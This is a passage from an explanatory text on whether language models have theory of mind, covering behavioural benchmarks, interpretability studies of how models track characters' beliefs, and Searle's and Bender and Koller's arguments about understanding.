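In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues gave the May 2024 version of GPT-4o all 243 combinations of Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the containers' real contents. They compared its predictions with a set of rules they wrote for how a sensible person would choose, and with simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full set best. Always choosing the nearby box would be right 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's answers fitted the full rules better than they fitted that shortcut.

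The researchers then rewrote the fruit problems as problems about films. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the drawback is waiting instead of walking. Every fruit problem has a film counterpart, so a system that reasons about beliefs and desires in general should give matching answers to both. GPT-4o's answers still fit the full rules best, but much less closely than before. A set of rules that ignored beliefs fit next best.

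The researchers also measured the correlation between GPT-4o's answers about fruit and its answers about films. A correlation of 1 means the two sets followed the same pattern, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
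| Both beliefs and likes | 0.39 |

The two tasks may not be quite equivalent, however. A person can take an apple from a box of apples and oranges without taking an orange, but can't watch a romantic action film without the romance. Someone who dislikes romance might sensibly wait for a pure action film, so part of the mismatch could be reasonable.

That objection doesn't apply to the comparisons within each task. Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's action predictions to calculate which beliefs and desires it should infer from each action, as in the 90% example, and compared these with its actual inferences. They also checked, more leniently, whether the belief or desire GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just explained. On both checks, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected, with fruit and with films.

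The researchers conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated. Less than near-perfect agreement can't establish that by itself, because a single procedure that sometimes makes mistakes would produce the same result. The model's failure on the lenient check is more worrying, since many different answers would have passed. But the researchers tested only one model, from 2024, which didn't reason in writing before answering. They expected other models to perform similarly.

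### Mary and the mouldy chips

Newer models also contradict themselves, and in much more ordinary stories. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to write short stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, and whether she will pay or report it. The model is then told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

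| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always said that the character didn't know, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she knew. Models scored far below 50% on the last question, which suggests that they were judging characters by facts only the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step about how dangerous the snake was and predicted that the neighbour would alert animal control.

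This is the opposite of the error some reasoning models make when they assume a character is mistaken. One possible explanation is that the wording of a question determines which pattern a model uses. A question about what somebody thinks might trigger the familiar false-belief pattern, while one about what they will do might lead the model to use all the facts in the story.

The high scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because the main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the crucial fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. But however a model reached that answer, it contradicts itself if it then predicts that the character will report the mould, since a person who doesn't know about mould can't report it. The question about reasonableness is less clear, because a model might think it asks whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea.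 Still, people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

When Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answers about what a character knew, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the character's behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67% to 96.9%. Asking the models to think step by step helped less. It seems the models could use the information but didn't do so unprompted.

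Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar effect in three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) correctly identified what characters knew in 99.4% of cases, but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, or 63.2% with a reminder. When they gave it a related question and answer instead of the reminder, it predicted behaviour correctly in 66% of cases, but its accuracy in judging reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14%. Both should have improved if the example had led Llama to work from what the character knew.

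A simpler explanation for some of the gains from reminders is that they hint that awareness matters. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options, on 200 SimpleToM questions about behaviour. Jev got 65% right. Adding the question about awareness, without an answer, raised this to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. Supplying "no" every time produced exactly the same choices as supplying Jev's own answers, so Jev didn't need to work out what each character knew to get the further gain.

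Chung and colleagues also tested two models from 2026 on a mixture of 891 SimpleToM questions, allowing them to reply only with an option's label. GPT-5.6 Luna got 49.7% right and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 67%. We can't compare these scores directly with the earlier ones, because a version of GPT-3.5 got 55.2% here, while GPT-3.5 averaged only 24.4% in the original study. The new scores suggest that newer models haven't all overcome the problem, at least in this format.

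### Predicting an opponent and beating one

SimpleToM asks models only for answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests therefore measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They contrast this with *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to other people's. They measure it by regret, which is how many points a player loses compared with the best possible play against that particular opponent:

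regret = (points from the best play) − (points the player got)

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, always playing paper earns 1 point per round, while choosing at random earns 0 on average. Llama 2 70B (2023) predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, was 0.97 points per round, about the same as for random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

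Choosing the three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but there is little reason to stick to it after watching that opponent play rock fifty times. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B (2024) the opponent's next move, its regret was still 0.24 points per round, so forgetting to make a prediction was not the only problem.

A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 (2025), had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly, with a regret of 0.07, but correctly predicted only 63.7% of its opponent's moves. Following those predictions would have lowered its score by 0.54 points per round. It apparently chose its moves by some means that it didn't use to answer questions about its opponent.

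A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds did well at both tasks, though nobody would say that it attributes beliefs to its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what a system achieves, whether or not it explicitly models another mind. Good play therefore can't show that a model understands its opponent. A mismatch between a model's predictions and its play is more informative, because it suggests that the two didn't come from a single model of the opponent.

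A model's answers and actions can also disagree in tasks that don't involve other people's beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b (2025) move through a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A model could therefore track other people's beliefs well and still score badly on functional tests because it has general trouble using the information it has.

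Planning ability doesn't explain every failure. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared people with o1-preview at persuading somebody to change a choice. People did 11% better when they had to find out the other party's preferences, for example by asking, but o1-preview did better when the researchers supplied those preferences. The model could plan, but it was worse than people at finding out what the other party wanted. Yet *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 failed a similar test with hidden preferences but persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did. Persuading people may not require a detailed model of the listener.

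### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents' actions and answers in the same tasks. Teams of agents, usually three, move objects around a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers check whether the objects are in the right places and ask the agents what their teammates know.

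In one task, an agent knew which kitchen cabinet a picture frame belonged on but couldn't enter the kitchen. It spent the first 15 turns on other things without telling anyone. A teammate guessed the wrong cabinet and told a third agent to put the frame there, and the correction came too late.

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three runs, although they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets success in three runs out of three against an average over single runs. Averaging the published scores across the seven models gives a fairer comparison:

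| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, average run | 19% | 5% |
| Answered the belief questions, average run | 19% | 45% |
| Completed the task in all three runs | 6% | 0% |
| Answered the belief questions in all three runs | 6% | 16% |

The gap between answering belief questions and completing tasks is large on the hard tasks, but on average there is none on the standard ones. The two Gemini models did better at completing the standard tasks than at answering belief questions about them. Three of the seven models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures.

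Juneja and colleagues had an AI agent write the hard tasks after seeing examples, 90% of which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed (80% for the standard tasks). As with ExploreToM's stories, the scores therefore don't estimate how models would do on ordinary cases. But the hard tasks were also harder for models whose failures weren't used to create them. Gemini Pro's average success, for example, fell from 39.2% on the standard tasks to 6.7% on the hard ones.

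Completing a task also takes much more than knowing what a teammate knows. A question about the teammate's beliefs may need just one good answer. Suppose the task requires 20 good decisions and a model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. It would succeed in about 12% of runs (0.9²⁰), and three times in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information, to exclude those that were too hard for other reasons. This shows that the agents could find the cabinets and move the objects. But when everyone has all the information, agents don't have to decide what to say, when to say it or to whom. The researchers traced 37 of the 40 failures they examined to breakdowns in sharing or using information about teammates. A failed task doesn't show whether the agent with the cabinet number didn't realise that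 its teammates lacked it, or realised this and put off sending the message.

### People also fail to use what they know

People also sometimes fail to act on what they know. Someone can know that a colleague missed a meeting and still refer to what was decided there as if the colleague had been present. Psychologists have documented limits on how well adults use theory of mind, and Saxena and colleagues cite research on people who can identify others' beliefs but have trouble using them to predict behaviour. A gap between what a system knows and what it does therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the system has no theory of mind.

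The reply works better for the household tasks than for SimpleToM. Coordinating three agents with one message each would be hard for people as well, and the main EnactToM results include no human teams for comparison. Mary's story is two sentences long and demands little memory or attention. A person who said that Mary didn't know about the mould and then predicted that she would report it would seem not to have connected the two questions. GPT-5 often made this kind of error, and people were more consistent on the same stories.

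Not all recent models show the gap. In Ackerman's game, GPT-5.2 nearly always acted correctly on what its teammate knew. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. A good test of those models would use unfamiliar situations and ask for a prediction, an inference and an action in each. The beliefs involved would be true as often as false.

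## What do a model's internal computations show?

Researchers can examine the calculations that lead to an open-weight model's answers, as they did for the small network that adds numbers on a clock face. Since 2024, several groups have studied models this way using stories about beliefs.

### Layers, attention heads and the internal state

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. Qwen2.5-14B (2024), which several of these experiments used, has 48 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to calculate the probabilities for the next token. The lists at every token and layer make up the model's internal state.

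At the start, the list for "cup" contains little more than which word it is. By the later layers, it may also contain information from elsewhere in the text, such as who filled the cup. Components called attention heads move this information between tokens. Qwen2.5-14B has 40 heads in each layer, or 1,920 altogether.

A head calculates a set of numbers called the query from the current token, and a set called a key from each earlier token. It copies the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The share it takes from each token is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that token's match score. If "beer" scores 3, "coffee" scores 1 and no other token matters, the head takes e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹), or 88%, of its information from "beer".

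### Reading a belief and changing it

To find out whether a model's internal state contains information about a belief, researchers train a probe, a simple program that predicts something from the state. If a probe can predict what a character believes, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, the temperature of a laptop's case is a good guide to how hard the processor is working, but heating the case doesn't make the processor work harder.

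A causal intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher changes part of the internal state, lets the model finish, and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size has little effect, that part of the state probably influences the answer.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tried both methods on Mistral-7B (2023). In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a statement to the story, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. For each attention head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads predicted the facts well. Most were no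 better than guessing about Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

They then shifted the outputs of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Direction of the shift | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
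| Random | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 66% | 85% | 58% |

The probes could detect the character's belief in the model's internal state, but shifting the state in the direction they identified had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about the facts may have overwhelmed the shift. Accuracy on false beliefs doubled only when the shift also separated the character's belief from the truth.

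Even that result needs careful interpretation, because a shift that made the model favour outdated answers would also raise its false-belief score. In Mistral, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly also rose, so the shift did more than replace one kind of error with another. In DeepSeek-7B, another small model from the same period, the false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but the true-belief score fell from 73% to 63%. The share with both versions correct rose only from 37% to 38%.

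### A lookback, step by step

Steering a belief doesn't show how the model got from the story to the belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced those steps in Llama-3-70B (2024), which has 80 layers. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains.

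1. The model labels things by their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first container and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. The labels for the characters and containers are in place between layers 20 and 34.
2. It attaches the labels for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", and those for Carla and the cup to "coffee". This information is at the drink words between layers 33 and 38.
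3. "Bob" and "bottle" in the question receive the same labels as before, and the model copies these to the final token. They match the labels attached to "beer", so the model retrieves the label "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that label to find "beer" and copies the word itself, which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The process works like a cloakroom, where one copy of a number goes on the coat and the owner keeps the other to reclaim it. Labels like these are useful because the model has to process the story before the question, with no information about which fact it will need.

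To check that the model carries a label before it fetches the word, the researchers used pairs of stories. Suppose the question in one story is about Carla's cup, and the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the internal state at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs, which means the state already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, which suggests that the state held a label for the drink's position and not yet the word.

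"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the predicted answer if the copied state contained only the label "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. A stored answer would not easily explain this. The labels also work with any names, containers and drinks, so the procedure is at least as general as a story template with blanks.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should also know that the cup contains coffee. Without that sentence, the right answer under the researchers' instructions is "unknown". The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom. Between layers 24 and 31, it uses this label to bring information about the observed character forward to the question. The researchers think this information is the label for Carla, but their two-character stories couldn't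 confirm this.

No character in these stories holds a false belief, though. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so the model could use much of the same procedure to answer questions about who did what. The researchers found similar steps in BigToM, whose characters do hold false beliefs, but called that evidence preliminary. The model also used different parts of its internal state for the two sets of stories, which is some evidence against a single mechanism for all belief questions.

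The researchers found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They chose these models because, of 15 models, only these two and Llama-3-70B got over 80% right both with and without statements about who could see whom. With three characters, all three models could still answer when nobody could see anyone else, but none was reliable when some characters could see others.

### One slot and two routers

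A false-belief story gives the model two possible answers, one that the character believes and one that is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a July 2026 paper by Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han, investigates how models distinguish between the two. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model must then complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

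The researchers searched for a small part of the internal state that controls the answer. To test a candidate, they copied it from a story with a different colour and checked whether the answer changed to that colour. They found such a part at the colour words and call it the value slot. A slot identified from questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the facts, and vice versa. In Qwen2.5-14B, a slot had on average 95% as much control over the other type of question as over the type used to identify it. The figure was 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. So the slot holds a colour, but it doesn't determine whether the model treats that colour as Anna's belief or as a fact.

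Another part of the state, at the end of the question, determines this. The researchers call it a router. They copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green bowl, into the incomplete sentence "The cup is". Models usually complete that sentence with the true colour, red. With the router copied in, the answer became blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, in every case. If the router had carried a colour, the answer would have become green.

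A corresponding router for reality switched answers from the believed colour to the true colour. The two routers are largely separate, because using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect.

The slot also controls beliefs that the model has to infer. In another text, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so she should think it is blue. In models without instruction training, a slot identified from stated beliefs controlled these inferred beliefs, and a slot identified from inferred beliefs controlled stated ones, at 74% to 97% of full strength. Changing whom Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases, as it should.

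Simple shortcuts can't easily explain these results. The researchers put the sentences in random order, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. They also included both colours in every conflicting story, which ruled out copying the only one available. To check how much this second precaution matters, they tested a small model that couldn't work out what one character thinks another believes. It got 94% right when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. The slot also worked when they replaced the colours with materials.

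The experiment is another example of how reading a model's state can give a different result from changing it. In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could tell perfectly from the state at a colour word whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But changing the slot at that word affected answers about belief and answers about reality almost equally. A researcher who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the model separates belief from fact at that point.

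### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

Slots and routers might belong to a mechanism that models use only for beliefs, or to a well-learned template for stories about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues tested this by comparing belief stories with tasks that have the same structure but no beliefs. They studied Qwen2.5-14B and, in less detail, Gemma-2-27B (2024).

| Task | The record is out of date | The record is up to date | Question |
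|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck before she drives off | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then moves it | Bob moves the truck, and somebody then photographs it | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
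| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, and then an item in `a` changes from R to S | `b = a`, and then an item in `a` changes from R to S | What is that item in `b`? |

In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps the old item, R, when the item in `a` changes to S. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so the item in `b` becomes S too. In 1990, the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik had used false photographs to compare preschool children's understanding of outdated pictures with their understanding of outdated beliefs. The belief and photograph tasks each used two further stories, about dyed hair and a misplaced library book.

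The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into the other. In some pairs, the only difference was whether the record was up to date. For example, Alice might miss a truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story and see it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. The right answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head signals only that Alice's information is out of date, copying its output into the story where she saw the move should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck was before.

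They measured the push in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to the difference between two tokens' logits multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7. A head's score was

(predicted answer − correct answer, after copying) − (predicted answer − correct answer, before copying)

where each answer stands for its logit. In other pairs, only the right answer differed, or both the answer and the status did.

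In Qwen, the heads that responded to whether the record was out of date were mainly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call these divergence heads. The heads that responded to a change in the answer were mainly in later layers, 36 to 46. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.21.

The researchers then checked whether these two groups work as separate steps that combine. If they do, a head that scores 2 when only the status changes and 1 when only the answer changes should score about 3 when both change. Across all 1,920 heads, the sums of the separate scores correlated with the scores for both changes at r = 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the status scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma, the correlation for the sums was 0.986. The sums slightly overstate the contribution of the answer heads in belief stories.

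Mostly the same heads detected outdated records in all three tasks. Divergence scores for beliefs correlated with those for code at 0.87 and those for photographs at 0.76.

Overlap between heads is not very strong evidence by itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the components that mattered most for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. Switching off a task's components reduced accuracy on that task more than switching off another task's components did, but only by 0.7 percentage points with one of the paper's two methods and 5.4 points with the other. The shared components were mostly MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, rather than attention heads. But in Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers examined more closely, the few shared heads had general-purpose roles. Heads like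 these could account for some of the overlap in Qwen. They probably don't account for all of it, because divergence and answer scores are only weakly correlated, but a stronger test is whether a signal from one task works in another.

To run that test, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the outputs of 22 divergence heads between outdated and up-to-date records in each task. They then used that difference to push the model towards the wrong answer in the same task or another one.

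| The model answers questions about | Push taken from beliefs | Push taken from photographs | Push taken from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each row shows the effect as a percentage of the effect from the task's own push. For beliefs, the push from photographs shifted the logits by 23.2 more than a random push did, compared with 20.9 for the push from beliefs and 15.6 for code. Reversing the direction reversed the effect, and assigning the same pushes to the wrong heads almost eliminated it.

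This is strong evidence against memorisation. If Qwen had stored the story of Alice and the truck, or had learned that people in stories look where they last saw things, its answer should depend on features of such stories. The Python code has no characters who leave or look for anything, so a signal that distinguishes a copied list from a renamed one should have no particular effect on Qwen's answer about where Alice goes. It had a large effect, which suggests that Qwen applies part of the same computation to the code and the story.

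A sufficiently abstract template could still explain the result. A rule such as "if something recorded the old value before the change, give the old value" covers all three tasks, and Sahin and colleagues accept that their regular stories do not rule out such strategies. But that rule applies to so many unfamiliar cases that it is close to a general procedure for simple outdated records. The transfer was also uneven. Signals from the code task had only 23% of the full effect on the photograph task, so the tasks probably share some but not all of their computations.

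Another weakness of the stories is that the outdated place always comes first, so a head that signals "choose the first place mentioned" would look just like one that detects an outdated belief. The researchers could separate these possibilities only in code, where they wrote programs that kept the right answer at the same position whether or not the list was a copy. The divergence heads still had 89% to 99% of their usual effect. The order of mention therefore can't explain the results for code, but it may contribute to those for stories. The experiments on slots and routers help address this problem because their sentences came in random order.

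Sahin and colleagues also examined 26 of the heads that come after the divergence heads. In false-belief stories, these heads normally directed 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. Removing the signal that the belief was out of date made them attend more to the new location. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines whether the model retrieves the old or the current value, and that a lookback like the one in Llama then fetches it.

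The model's answers changed much less. Removing the signal made the model choose the new location in only 5.3% of false-belief stories, even though the researchers used a change four times the average difference between the two kinds of story. Adding the signal to true-belief stories made it choose the old location 31.1% of the time. A larger change mostly produced answers that were neither location. So the signal influences the answer, but so do other parts of the model.

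### Two readings of a shared mechanism

A sceptic can fairly say that Qwen treats Alice like a photograph, as a record that can go out of date. A mechanism that only detects outdated records would pass the classic false-belief task, but it would leave out most of what people do when they reason about each other, such as working out what someone has noticed, been told or wants. Butterfill and Apperly described a similar possibility in people, who might track what others know without representing it as a belief. Brain imaging suggests that people also have some more specialised machinery, because one region at the side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, but researchers disagree about how to interpret this.

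On a more favourable reading, a belief is one of many things that can be out of date, and a system that recognises what these things have in common has learned something general. A shopkeeper who uses the same arithmetic for prices and eggs can still add prices. If the model had a separate mechanism for Sally-Anne stories, we would have more reason to suspect that it had learned the test.

Both readings fit the same results because they concern different questions. A model's use of the same mechanism across tasks is good evidence that it isn't relying on stored answers, but poor evidence that it represents anything distinctive about minds, such as how beliefs combine with desires to produce actions. Whether such a mechanism could amount to understanding is a separate question.

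Other contexts seem to share this machinery. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared beliefs with paintings, hypothetical situations and the past in three models with about three billion parameters. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting. A router identified in one context also worked in the others, and beliefs were not a special case. The transfer scored between 0.71 and 0.89, where 0 is the effect of a random swap and 1 is full control.

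They also found that a model can use separate parts of its state to report a fact and to reason with it. They gave Qwen2.5-3B (2024) a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Changing one part of the model's state always changed the colour it reported but never the recipient it named. A different part controlled the recipient. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3-3B. If larger models do something similar with beliefs, that might help explain why GPT-5 can answer that Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips and then predict that she will report them.

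There is also some evidence that different attention heads specialise in tracking beliefs and facts. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design and run experiments on Pythia-1B (2023). The texts included a belief that contradicted a well-known fact, such as James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one head in the fourth layer reduced accuracy on what people like James believe from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts was still 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

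The head may be dedicated to beliefs, or it may just help the model repeat what the text says, including what James believes, instead of recalling what it learned in training. One could test this by replacing James with a newspaper or a road sign that gives the wrong city. If switching off the head did as much damage there, the head wouldn't be specific to beliefs. A more specialised mechanism could also exist at a finer scale, since Li and Subramani found that sets of individual neurons were much more specific to a task than sets of larger components.

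### Could an intervention create the effect it finds?

An intervention on a model can mislead researchers. It may put the model into a state that never occurs when it reads ordinary text, and the answer may then change by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Similarly, hot-wiring a car shows that certain wires lead to the starter, but not that drivers normally start the car that way. The risk of being misled is greater when researchers search through many possible changes for one that works, as they did to find the slots and routers.

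In one experiment by Steele and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a random part of the model's state switched the answer to the colour in the painting 58% of the time. A direction calculated from the average difference between contexts did no better. Swapping the part that the researchers found by searching switched the answer 100% of the time, so only the difference of 42 percentage points is evidence for their mechanism.

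Removing a component during an ordinary run is a better check, because it shows whether the model depends on that component when nobody has added anything. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2.2%. Removing the router for the other type of question, or a random part of the same size, had almost no effect. The routers are therefore probably part of how this model normally answers such questions. This kind of evidence is weaker for the divergence signal, because removing it while the model processed false-belief stories changed few answers.

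All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and most have fewer than 30 billion parameters. The texts are short and regular, and mostly involve a single change. Sahin and colleagues haven't yet tried their interventions on stories with repeated changes or stories about what one character thinks another believes. The experiments also don't cover reasoning models, which can work out part of an answer in writing before giving it.

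The same methods could help explain why reasoning models failed when a flower was in plain view. Researchers could vary how Adu finds out that the flower has moved and check whether every version changes the output of the same divergence heads. If each version changes the output of different heads, the model is more likely to have a template with separate conditions than a general procedure.

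## Would general inference be enough for understanding?

None of the models in the experiments passed every test. A model that did would work out where John will look for his cat whether he gets a phone call, hears a miaow or sees the cat as he walks in, and its predictions, explanations and actions would always agree. It would have a general procedure for working out what people believe. Whether it would also understand what John believes depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with test scores.

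### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, unlike Block's table of stored replies, applies to systems that work out their answers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however the program produces its answers.

Searle's main example was a type of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. Suppose a story says that a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this, because the programmers had given it an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. The outline is close to a story template, but Searle thought his objection applied to any program.

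Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and people hand him sheets of Chinese symbols along with rules in English for which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. He eventually gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. When he gets a story in English, he answers equally well and knows that it is about a hamburger. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he answers in Chinese.

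The rules in Searle's Chinese room can be arbitrarily sophisticated. They could include a complete procedure for keeping track of who saw what in a story, and Searle could follow it to produce the Chinese word for "basket" without knowing that the story was about a cat. Evidence that a model uses general inference therefore makes no difference to his argument. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as one. But he thinks that brains produce understanding through their physical powers, and that running a program isn't enough to reproduce those powers.

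The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer doesn't produce real understanding of language, from a broader one, that human minds aren't computational systems. Only the narrow conclusion is relevant to whether general inference would be enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the system he is part of might. That system also includes the rules, the symbols and his notes. Similarly, a person can understand English although none of their neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

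Dennett defended the systems reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Searle had written to him that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had claimed they did, because the systems reply attributes understanding to the larger system and not to the man. The same distinction applies after the man has memorised everything. He can produce the right symbols when asked in Chinese where John will look, but if he is then asked in English what the question was, he doesn't know. His ignorance shows that he doesn't understand, but it less clearly shows that nothing inside him does.

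Searle thought the systems reply begged the question. The only reason to believe that the man contains a second system, one that understands Chinese, is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But Searle claims to have shown that no program could be enough for understanding, so the burden of proof is on him.

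That leaves his strong sense that the idea is absurd, which is hard to trust given the size of a real program. To calculate one token of GPT-3's output by hand, the man would need roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters. At one parameter per second, that would take about 5,500 years. Someone who could do this in his head at conversational speed would be so unlike any real person that it is hard to say what would or wouldn't be going on inside him.

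### Can a system learn meaning from words alone?

The man in the room lacks, among other things, any link between the symbols and what they are about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point about language models in 2020. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects those marks to what a speaker intends to communicate. A model trained only on text gets only form, so they argued that it has no way to learn meaning.

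In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

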